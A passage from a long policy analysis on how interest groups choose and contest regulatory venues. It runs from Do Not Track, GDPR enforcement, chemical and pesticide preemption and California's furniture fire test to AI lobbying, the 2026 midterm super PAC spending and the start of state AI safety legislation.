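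They also fought over whether the signal should be on by default. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send it unless users turned it off. Advertisers replied that a default didn't express anyone's choice, so they had no duty to respect it. Their argument had some merit, since the group had agreed that the signal should reflect a user's decision. But a signal that few people knew how to switch on would also have cost advertisers very little.

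In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertising industry's proposal as a basis for the standard. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and a leading privacy advocate in the group, resigned that month because he saw no prospect of agreement. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's self-regulatory body, left in September. W3C closed the group in January 2019 without finishing the standard, saying that too few companies were using it.

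W3C works by consensus, which in practice favoured whoever was content with no agreement. Advertisers could keep tracking people for as long as the talks went on. They had taken part while regulators and the White House seemed likely to act, and they had less reason to compromise as that threat faded. Technology companies had been in a similar position in California's legislature before Mactaggart's initiative. Advocates were present and had a voice in the group, but they had no way to make advertisers worse off if the talks failed.

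In 2013 California passed a law requiring websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but a site could comply by announcing that it ignored the signal. Mactaggart told the Senate that the CCPA's right to opt out built heavily on Do Not Track. He said people would set their browser once, and every site they visited would have to stop selling their data. The state attorney general's 2020 regulations required businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request. The same year, a group of researchers, publishers, browser makers and advocates published such a signal, the Global Privacy Control.

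The new signal is technically almost the same as the old one, but it has a narrower purpose, to stop the sale and sharing of data. A statute defines those terms, so advertisers couldn't delay the signal by arguing about their meaning in a working group. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's claims, including that it had ignored the signal. Other states have since adopted similar requirements, and in 2025 several of them coordinated checks on whether companies were complying, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A New Era of US Privacy Enforcement Has Only Just Begun*.

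Industry has kept resisting the signal in the states. A lobbying email obtained by The Record objected to giving one state's attorney general broad authority to make rules for it, and Connecticut's law as passed in 2022 required companies to honour a signal without letting a regulator specify its form. The signal also covers only people whose browsers send it, and the most popular browsers have not offered it as a built-in setting. A California law passed in 2025 will require browsers to do so from January 2027. The W3C is also involved again, and one of its groups has taken up the Global Privacy Control as a draft standard now that a legislature has settled the question that defeated its predecessor.

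### Choosing a regulator in Europe

The European Union has one privacy law for all its members, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but companies can still influence which country's regulator applies it to them. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases involving that company. That country is Ireland for Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, and Luxembourg for Amazon. A French or German group can file a complaint about Facebook at home, but the Irish regulator will lead the investigation.

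Most of these companies set up in Ireland before the GDPR applied, and low taxes explain that better than lenient privacy enforcement does. But which office a company makes responsible for data can still affect which regulator handles its cases. In January 2019 France's regulator fined Google €50 million, and could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data. That same week Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's regulator took the lead in later cases.

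Under the rule, other countries' regulators can object to the lead regulator's draft decision. If the regulators can't agree, a board of all the national regulators decides. In December 2020 Ireland's regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data. After other regulators objected, the final fine, announced in September 2021, was €225 million.

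## Chemicals and pesticides: state action, federal reform and local bans

American technology companies are still asking Congress for a privacy law that overrides the states. Chemical manufacturers got a limited override of state law in 2016. States had spent more than a decade restricting chemicals that the federal government left alone, and Congress responded with the Lautenberg Act, which strengthened the federal regulator's powers and took some power away from the states. Environmental groups never agreed on whether this was a good trade.

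### Why the 1976 law left regulators weak

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of most industrial and household chemicals, though not pesticides, drugs or food additives. EPA's first inventory listed over 60,000 chemicals already in use, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. Companies could keep selling each of these chemicals until EPA made a case against it.

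Before EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it usually had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, an article from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that EPA often couldn't make that finding without the data it wanted from the tests.

To restrict a chemical, EPA had to show that the risk justified the cost of reducing it and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1989, after ten years of work, it finished a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court struck down most of the rule in 1991, finding that the agency lacked "substantial evidence". GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a report from Congress's audit office, counted only five existing chemicals that EPA had restricted as unreasonable risks since 1976. GAO gave the same figure in 2013.

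Advocates therefore had little to gain from lobbying EPA, because even a sympathetic agency with its own toxicologists and economists struggled to build a case that would survive in court. State legislators did not have to build such a case and could ban a chemical after reading a few published studies and hearing from a worried paediatrician.

The European Union moved the burden of proof to producers in REACH, its chemicals regulation, which took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with more data for larger quantities. This lowers the cost of making a case against a chemical, since advocates can start from tests that somebody else paid for. A long-term cancer study in rodents can cost millions of dollars, more than most campaign groups could spend on a single substance. (The companies supplying the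 data have an interest in the results, and German government scientists have found many of the files incomplete.)

### How state bans led to federal reform

TSCA preempted state rules from the start, but generally only after EPA had acted on the same chemical. Since EPA almost never acted, states were free to set their own rules. In 2003 California passed a ban on two groups of flame retardants that were building up in people's bodies. Maine and Washington restricted a third in 2007, and both then passed broader laws on chemicals in children's products. In 2010 SAFER States, a network of state advocacy groups, and its allies counted 71 chemical safety laws passed in 18 states over eight years. Such a network lets a small group in one state borrow a bill, and the scientific case for it, from another.

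The American Chemistry Council, the manufacturers' main association, endorsed modernising TSCA in 2009. Its members had to keep track of a growing number of state rules, and retailers were dropping ingredients that worried their customers. A stronger EPA could reassure the public and, if the law was written the right way, replace the states as regulator.

The argument in Congress was largely about how far federal reform should replace state restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in Proposed Amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2015), the main Senate bill would have blocked new state restrictions for up to several years while EPA assessed a chemical. The House bill's preemption was possibly broader for new chemicals and new uses. A third bill, from Senators Barbara Boxer of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, would have ended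 TSCA's express preemption.

The Environmental Defense Fund, a large national group, helped negotiate the Senate bill, while many state-based groups attacked its preemption terms. Privacy groups later divided in a similar way, and Californians were again especially reluctant to trade away powers they were already using. The American Chemistry Council's *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019) credits years of negotiation involving industry, environmental, public health, animal rights and labour organisations. President Obama signed the final bill on 22 June 2016.

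### What states kept and what they gave up

EPA gained considerable authority. It can now order tests directly, must ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical is too risky, and no longer has to prove that it has chosen the least burdensome remedy. It must also keep reviewing existing chemicals, with at least 20 high-priority reviews under way from the end of 2019.

The current section 18 of TSCA sets out what the states kept in the bargain. States can keep enforcing restrictions on specific chemicals that they adopted before 22 April 2016. They can also keep acting under any state law in effect on 31 August 2003. This protects California's Proposition 65, the 1986 law behind the state's cancer warnings. People can still sue for injuries under state law, and states can still require companies to report information that EPA doesn't ask for.

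When EPA starts to evaluate a high-priority chemical, it publishes a scope listing the uses and hazards it will consider. From that date, states may not create new restrictions on those uses. This *pause* ends when EPA publishes its evaluation or misses its deadline, whichever comes first. EPA has three years to finish an evaluation, with a possible six-month extension, and should publish the scope in the first six months, so a pause should last no more than about three years.

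Permanent preemption comes later, when EPA either issues a final rule restricting the chemical or formally finds that it presents no unreasonable risk. It displaces state restrictions on the uses and hazards that EPA considered, including those that survived the pause. If EPA finds no unreasonable risk, there may be no federal restriction to replace the state one, which leaves vacuum preemption for that use.

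| When the state acted | During EPA's review | After final EPA action on the same use |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 April 2016 | Stays in force | Stays in force |
| At any time, under a state law in effect on 31 August 2003 | Stays in force | Stays in force |
| After 22 April 2016 but before EPA published the scope | Stays in force | Displaced, unless EPA grants a waiver |
| After EPA published the scope | Barred, unless EPA grants a waiver | Barred, unless EPA grants a waiver |

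A state can ask EPA for a waiver from the pause. EPA must grant it if the restriction doesn't unduly burden interstate commerce or violate federal law, and if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science. EPA must also grant one if the state enacted or proposed the restriction early enough. If EPA doesn't answer within 110 days, approval is automatic, but the waiver lasts only until EPA publishes its evaluation.

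Waivers from permanent preemption are much harder to get. The state must show "compelling conditions" as well as sound science, and EPA may refuse a waiver even if the state meets every requirement. EPA has 180 days to decide, but the waiver is not automatically approved if it misses that deadline. Anyone may challenge either kind of decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

The Environmental Defense Fund predicted in its explanation of the deal (EDF 2016) that few states would act during a pause, because EPA's final decision would displace whatever they did a few years later. That seems right, and it puts advocates who delay at a disadvantage. A state group now does best to get its law passed before EPA publishes a scope. After that, the group depends on a state agency with the lawyers and toxicologists to apply for a waiver. But EPA reviews only a few dozen of the tens of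 thousands of chemicals at a time, so most remain open to state action.

### Courts and Congress since 2016

EPA has continued to lose in court despite its new powers. In 2024 it issued rules on methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent that has killed people who used it indoors, and on the last type of asbestos still in use. On 15 September 2026, the appeals court that had struck down EPA's first asbestos rule also struck down the methylene chloride rule. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, Engler and Schmit, 2026) explains that the court found EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence. *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger* (Hitchcock, 2026) gives the reaction of Toxic-Free Future, an advocacy group that had wanted the ban. With no federal rule in force, states are probably free to restrict the solvent again, but each would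 have to act separately.

Courts can also use the evidence requirement to reject rules that are too lenient. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that a different appeals court sent back EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some kinds of exposure unregulated. Challengers can file in the region where they are based, so both sides have some choice of court.

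EPA collects fees from chemical companies to help pay for its reviews. Its authority to do so was due to expire on 30 September 2026, which gave manufacturers a chance to seek changes to TSCA in Congress. House Republicans released a broad draft revision of the law in January, and a Senate committee released a narrower one, mostly about faster approval of new chemicals, in February. In the client alert *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), Wiley Rein regretted that the Senate draft did little about preemption when state restrictions were multiplying.

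The House draft doesn't amend the preemption section either. EWG's *How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* (2026), from an environmental advocacy group, argues that the bill would still endanger state laws by pushing EPA towards weaker findings that then displace stronger state rules. The group lists bans on PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in textiles in six states and in firefighting foam in ten. Its argument is sound for uses that EPA reviews, but states keep their authority over uses that EPA leaves out. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a separate EPA proposal to leave some uses out of its reviews, which could give states more room to regulate.

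One small edit in the draft could weaken state laws more than EWG suggests. At present, preemption follows from "the determination described in section 6(i)(1)", a finding that a chemical does *not* present an unreasonable risk. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) deletes the words about not presenting a risk. Read literally, the new text would let any finding displace state restrictions, even a finding that the chemical does present an unreasonable risk, while EPA spent years writing its own rule. A court might reject that reading because the heading of the preemption clause would still refer to chemicals "found not to present" a risk.

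The draft would also narrow the right to petition EPA. Anyone can now petition EPA to issue, amend or repeal a rule restricting a chemical. Under the draft, anyone, including a company that dislikes an existing restriction, could still ask EPA to amend or repeal a rule, but people who wanted a new one could ask only that EPA consider the chemical for a high-priority review.

Health advocates have complained about the process as well as the text. At the House hearing in January, Democrat Paul Tonko recalled that the 2016 law had followed years of bipartisan meetings with all interested groups (transcript from the law firm Bergeson & Campbell). In August more than 30 scientists and health advocates told the Senate committee that it was sidelining scientific and health voices, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

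Neither draft has become law. Congress put off the changes as the midterm elections approached and extended the fee authority only to 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). After Democrats won both chambers, Aidala thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably leave the rest of the law alone (*The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026). Senator Pete Ricketts introduced another bill, the Sound Science Act, in April (congress.wiki, *Sound Science Act of 2026*, 2026). It would narrow the risks that count as unreasonable.

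### Industry's case for uniform rules

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* (2026) asks for a predictable system based on science and risk, which it says Congress intended in 2016. Manufacturers have good reasons to want this. A company can't easily make one carpet for Minnesota and another for Wisconsin, and following dozens of changing state lists costs money even when the rules are similar. Few states have enough toxicologists to assess hundreds of chemicals. A national rule also protects people in states whose legislatures would never pass a similar one.

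None of this requires the national rule to be lenient or to be a ceiling. A company that wants a single product line can build it to the strictest state's rule, though that may cost more. The argument is weakest for vacuum preemption, which makes the rules uniform but removes a protection that a state's own legislators chose. Some manufacturers willingly accepted one state's rule for the whole country when it helped sell their products.

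### California's furniture test

In 1975 California began enforcing Technical Bulletin 117, a fire test that required the bare foam inside furniture to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds. The test didn't require flame retardants, but adding them was the cheapest way to pass. Through the California effect, treated foam ended up in sofas sold across the country. In a study published in 2012, Heather Stapleton of Duke University and colleagues found flame retardants in 85% of the 102 American couches they tested.

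Like the ISO cigarette test, this one used conditions that rarely occur in practice. In a real fire, the cover fabric usually burns first, and by the time the flame reaches the foam, it is much larger than the one in the test. Researchers found little evidence that treated foam made furniture safer. The chemicals also escaped into household dust, and some were linked to cancer and to harm to children's development.

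From 2007, California legislators tried several times to change the test or restrict the chemicals, and failed. Citizens for Fire Safety, which described itself as a coalition of fire professionals, doctors and community activists, opposed these efforts and campaigned in other states too. In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* reported in its series *Playing with Fire* that the group's only members were Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL, the largest makers of flame retardants. One of the group's witnesses, the burn surgeon David Heimbach, had told California senators about a baby who burned to death on a pillow without flame retardants, but the newspaper could find no such case.

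Tobacco companies had also used front groups with friendly names, but Citizens for Fire Safety had a more persuasive story for a hearing because it could contrast burned children with a statistical risk of cancer. Advocates needed chemists to explain why the test didn't work, and firefighters to answer the claim that advocates were putting families in danger. They had both, but for five years this wasn't enough to win a vote.

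A month after the *Tribune* series, Governor Jerry Brown ordered the agency that ran the test to revise it. The new version, Technical Bulletin 117-2013, became compulsory in January 2015. It checks whether a smouldering cigarette sets the furniture alight, and manufacturers can usually pass it without flame retardants. Chemtura sued to block the new test and lost.

Three companies had gained a large market through control over a national standard, but a state agency ran this standard, and an elected governor could overrule the agency. Health groups had no comparable official to appeal to over the cigarette test. Congress then made the California standard, already national in practice, federal law from June 2021. It barred states from setting other fire tests for furniture but left their rules on chemical hazards alone.

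### Local pesticide bans in two countries

Pesticides come under a separate federal law, which lets states regulate products that EPA has approved. In 1985 the small town of Casey, Wisconsin, began requiring permits for some kinds of spraying. The town refused to let Ralph Mortier, a landowner, spray from the air. In *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier*, decided in June 1991, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law didn't prevent towns from regulating pesticides. The ruling left each state free to decide how much power its towns should have.

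Pesticide makers, lawn-care companies and farm groups therefore went to the state legislatures. By 2013, the advocacy group Beyond Pesticides counted 43 states that barred or limited local pesticide rules, compared with 18 that preempted local smoking bans at the end of 2000. In 29 of the 43, the wording closely followed a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together companies and conservative state legislators. The town's court victory had alerted the industry before most other towns had pesticide rules to defend.

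In Canada, by contrast, local bans spread. Hudson, a small Quebec town, banned the nonessential use of pesticides in May 1991, a month before the *Mortier* decision, after a local dermatologist had spent years raising the subject at council meetings. Two lawn-care companies took the town to court, but Canada's Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2001. Toronto passed a similar by-law in 2003. By the end of 2010, more than 150 municipalities had such by-laws, and Quebec and Ontario had passed province-wide restrictions.

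*The "Mouse That Roared"* (Pralle 2006) uses the Canadian campaign to argue that changing the principle people use to judge a policy can matter more than changing the policy's image. A town council has to argue with federal toxicologists over whether a pesticide is safe at the approved dose, but residents can decide for themselves whether a weed-free lawn is worth any avoidable risk. A local group needs much less expertise to address the second question. Canada's Supreme Court helped by citing the precautionary principle, the idea that governments needn't wait for full scientific certainty before preventing serious harm.

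Pralle also points out that venue shopping includes keeping an issue out of unfavourable venues, and that it can backfire. In the Hudson case, campaigners kept the decision in town halls and away from the federal agency that approves pesticides, and the companies' lawsuit backfired by turning one town's by-law into a national precedent.

Timing probably explains part of the difference between the countries. Pralle compared them in a separate paper on timing and sequence in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* (Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, 2006). The American ruling came when few towns had acted, so the industry faced little organised opposition in state capitals. The Canadian ruling came ten years later, when by-laws were already spreading and provincial politicians could see that voters liked them. Two countries are too few to rule out other causes, such as the strength of farm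 lobbies in American legislatures.

The industry argues that EPA already reviews pesticides and that town councils lack the expertise to question the agency's decisions. That is a good argument against a council setting its own safe dose, but it is weak when a council simply decides it doesn't want decorative spraying.

Maryland is one of the few states that do not expressly ban local pesticide rules. In 2015, the state's Montgomery County restricted the use of lawn pesticides on private property. A court ruled against the county in 2017, a decision the trade association RISE welcomed in the magazine Greenhouse Management, but an appeals court restored the restrictions in 2019.

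Ontario's ban, which took effect in 2009, overrode municipal by-laws, including any stricter ones. Campaigners mostly accepted this because the provincial rule was strong and covered places that had never passed a by-law. But the override also meant that one provincial government could undo the work of many towns. By 2022 most provinces had some kind of ban, but Manitoba was abandoning its own. Taylor (2022), in *Into the Weeds*, a sympathetic account in an opinion magazine, reported that Manitoba had listened to homeowners, the federal pesticide regulator and the province's municipalities, which wanted to spray their weeds again.

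## The money, staff and members behind AI advocacy

Tobacco, chemical and technology companies could usually afford lobbyists in more places than their opponents. AI companies have the same advantage in lobbying, but in the 2026 congressional elections, campaign groups that wanted stricter AI rules outspent those that wanted lighter ones.

### Lobbyists in Washington and the state capitals

The older technology companies still have the biggest federal lobbying budgets, but the newer AI developers are catching up. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger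 på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years.

Anthropic, which supports more regulation than OpenAI does, had a larger lobbying budget than OpenAI, but it spent only part of that budget on safety rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and cybersecurity among the company's other lobbying subjects.

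Lobbying on AI has also spread well beyond the companies that build it. Lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier, and over 100 clients hired lobbyists for the first time (Oprysko, 2026, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*). Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* reports that the number of AI lobbyists grew nearly 170% over three years. Software and services companies account for only 30% of them. Many of the rest work for hospitals, banks, media companies and manufacturers, which mostly use AI rather than build it. A bank may care about liability for biased lending decisions but not about testing models for biological weapons risks, so safety groups don't face all 3,570 AI lobbyists on any one issue.

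Many advocacy groups are charities, and American tax law limits their lobbying in a way that it doesn't limit companies'. Under an optional test, a charity can spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends in a year, with the percentage falling in steps to 5% of anything above $1.5 million, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity reaches that maximum when it spends $17 million a year, and Meta spent nearly six times the maximum on lobbying in one quarter.

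The allowance has to cover Congress and all fifty state legislatures. Amazon spent about $160,000 a year on lobbying in Virginia around the time it got its privacy bill passed. At that rate, and with no lobbying in Washington, the richest charity could cover six states and a charity with a $2 million budget could cover one. At the $44,000 that the industry's privacy coalition reported in Maine, the richest charity could cover 22 states and the smaller one five. These figures are rough because Amazon was also lobbying on other subjects, but they show why a national group needs local affiliates or volunteers to work in many states.

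The limit applies only to legislation. A charity may spend as much as it likes commenting on an agency's proposed rule or sitting on a standards committee. Moving a decision out of a legislature therefore removes the limit, but increases these groups' need for technical staff. Charities can also set up a sister organisation that may lobby without limit, but gifts to it aren't tax-deductible.

Public records are incomplete for both sides. Federal lobbying reports give one total for each client, not divided by issue, so any figure for "AI lobbying" is an estimate. People who spend less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying don't have to register, which can leave out a chief executive or a scientist who meets senators. As Fortune pointed out, the federal totals also exclude state lobbying, on which large technology companies spend heavily. Nonprofits publish their revenue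 and staff numbers in annual tax returns, but these can appear almost a year late, and they don't separate a civil-rights group's AI work from its work on housing or voting.

### The campaign groups of 2026

Leading the Future, the largest industry network, began in August 2025. It is built around a *super PAC*, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but is barred from giving money to candidates or coordinating with them. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among its other large donors.

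Estimates of how much Leading the Future raised vary widely. In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June WYSU (2026) gave a figure of more than $75 million. Part of the gap may be money in affiliates such as Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Some of the spending is also hard to trace. The network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

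Meta set up its own groups, mainly for state elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists $45 million for one called American Tech Excellence and $20 million for a California committee, along with groups for Texas and Illinois. By the time Leading the Future had spent $26.3 million, Meta's groups had spent only $1.9 million. The unspent money could still influence state legislators, because their campaigns are much cheaper than those for Congress and they know Meta could fund an opponent.

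The main network on the other side is Public First, which two former members of Congress, one from each party, helped lead. It has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: one bipartisan, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave to the super PACs. The nonprofit has also received at least $30 million from donors it has not named.

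Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. This restriction matters less than it might seem to, because the nonprofit can spend more of its other money on candidates if Anthropic's gift pays for lobbying and advertising about AI policy.

Teachers' unions, technology workers and Democratic donors funded a third set of groups. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together spent against candidates they saw as too close to the AI industry, hoping to make the industry's support a political liability. They gave organised labour a role in the campaign that it had not had in the September letter on frontier safety.

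Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI super PACs on the congressional elections. Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million, and the groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million. (Another tracker, which White (2026) describes in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counts $79 million across 68 seats.) AI companies and a few rich individuals gave much more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts to both camps. Some of that remained unspent, including just over $20 million at Leading the Future, and some paid for work that doesn't count as spending on a candidate.

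### What the midterm results can show

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future, backed by industry donors, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First, backed by safety donors, spent about $15 million to support him, almost twice as much. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry donors defeated the candidate they most disliked but did not get one who agreed with them.

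Both networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and took this as a sign that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats. The results for the candidates Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats, follow party lines closely:

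| Candidates | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats backed by Leading the Future | 1 | 0 |
| Republicans backed by Leading the Future | 0 | 3 |
| Democrats backed by Public First | 4 | 0 |
| Republicans backed by Public First | 1 | 4 |

A candidate's party alone predicts 12 of these 13 results. Public First did better overall mainly because it backed more Democrats, including Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by the industry network beat the Republican backed by the safety network. The only Republican winner was Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who also had $13.5 million in support from cryptocurrency groups.

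Gage lists 11 targets for Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, but Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so they targeted ten people. All ten lost, and nine were Republicans. The Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth, the Los Angeles Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is very little evidence.

Political groups can also inflate their win rates by backing candidates who are already likely to win. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which the AI groups copied, announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Small donations to likely winners may earn their gratitude, but they don't change who sits in Congress.

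Legislators who fear expensive attacks may drop a bill before any campaign group spends money against them, and this effect would not show up in election results. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores could have worked as a warning to other state legislators, even though the rival who beat him held similar views. The warning is probably less frightening since the network's defeats. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects members of Congress to worry less about industry money and to pass stronger legislation early in 2027. If they do, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from the safety groups' spending and how much from the new Democratic majority. Even in ordinary lobbying, the side that spent more won only about half the time in the study of 98 federal issues.

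### Who supplies the evidence

Legislators and officials also need information, and companies know more about their own AI systems than anyone else. Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts in 2024 how AI companies influence American policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. These are the impressions of a small group, so they are more useful for identifying how companies may influence policy than for measuring how much they do.

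Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry. Leach argues that they told stories about technological progress that made some kinds of regulation seem impractical or even un-American. But a witness's employer doesn't always predict their testimony. The insiders invited to the last hearing included former OpenAI staff who criticised the company. At the second, Amodei appeared beside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading computer scientists who were worried about catastrophic risk. The senators who run the committee decide whom to invite, and a famous scientist can be more useful to them than a group with many members.

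Anyone can send a comment to a federal agency, so comments are a better test of who has evidence to offer. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses sent 709 of them, more than any other type of commenter. The researchers used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited, then compared the groups, adjusting for comment length.

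Businesses cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. In texts of the same length, a civil-society group cited 2.3 times as many sources as a business, a university 2.4 times as many and a trade association 1.7 times as many. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Companies may describe their experience and leave the legal argument to their association.

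Safety groups can clearly produce well-documented comments. But a count of citations doesn't capture what a company knows from running its own systems, and Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether agencies changed anything in response. They also left out mass-comment campaigns and attachments shorter than two pages. That was reasonable, since earlier research found that mass comments hardly affect final rules, but a group with many members and few experts is most likely to send those kinds of comments.

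Older research on influence is less encouraging for these groups. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) covered more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted, and the effect grew as businesses sent a larger share of the comments. None of those rules was about AI. The two studies suggest that better-sourced comments alone won't give advocacy groups equal influence. An agency may pay more attention to who could sue over a rule or whose cooperation it needs to enforce it.

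### Public opinion, members and coalitions

Public opinion is safety groups' largest resource, but also the one they control least. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim nevertheless judges that AI decided few contests apart from some local ones. Both can be true, because voters may care about AI without it changing which party they choose.

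Voters also voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Like the city smoking bans, these measures concerned something residents could see, and campaigners didn't need a laboratory. The results are much less useful to a group that wants independent audits of frontier models, because a town can refuse a building permit but can't inspect a model that a company trains somewhere else.

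Coalitions let groups pool their resources. Child-safety organisations can bring parents to a hearing, catastrophic-risk groups can bring engineers, and unions can bring members in every state. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits an alliance of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, supporters of President Trump and left-wing politicians with helping to stop Congress twice in 2025 from overriding state AI laws. Such an alliance is easier to hold together to oppose a bill than to pass one, since its members can object to the same clause for different reasons.

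Journalists do research that small advocacy groups couldn't pay for. White and the news site Transformer run public databases of campaign spending on AI, so an advocate in a state capital can find out within minutes who is paying for an advertisement.

### Anthropic's money and the charge of capture

Some critics don't regard Public First as a safety group. Citation Needed's *Public First*, an entry in White's database, mentions the suspicion that Anthropic is promoting policies that would benefit it. Campaign Legal Center treats Anthropic's and Andreessen's gifts as part of the same effort by a few companies and investors to gain political influence. Carney (2026), writing from the right, argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies don't need to capture regulations they created.

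The economic version of this charge is that safety rules have fixed costs. A risk plan or an outside audit costs a small developer almost as much as a large one, so it takes up a larger share of the small developer's budget and protects the large one from competition. Rules can also favour one large company over another. If Anthropic already publishes a safety plan, a law requiring one costs it little and may make a stricter law less likely.

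Defenders of Anthropic can answer that laws such as SB 53 exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. If such rules mainly protected large developers, OpenAI's president would have little reason to pay for a campaign against them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) gives Anthropic's own explanation, which is that the country needs flexible regulation that lets people enjoy AI's benefits.

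The reply deals well with the claim about small competitors, but less well with the claim that Anthropic prefers mild rules to strict ones. A better test would be whether the company supports rules that would burden it, and whether the groups it funds will campaign for rules it opposes. Its support for SB 53 doesn't settle this, because the law required little new of it. Outsiders also can't tell how independent Public First is while so many of its donors are anonymous.

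Relying on a few donors is a problem even when their motives are good. Many organisations concerned with catastrophic risk have depended on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If such a donor changes priorities, the groups can lose staff in Washington and the states at the same time. The American Federation of Teachers, which helps fund Guardrails Alliance, relies instead on dues from about 1.8 million members. Its funding is therefore more secure, but its members expect it to put schools and jobs ahead of frontier models.

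## AI safety laws in the states

The groups most worried about an AI catastrophe have few donors and members, but they have won laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois, three of the six most populous states. Groups worried about discrimination by AI won an earlier law in Colorado but lost it before it took effect.

### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. They were Encode Justice (now Encode), Economic Security Action California and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk.

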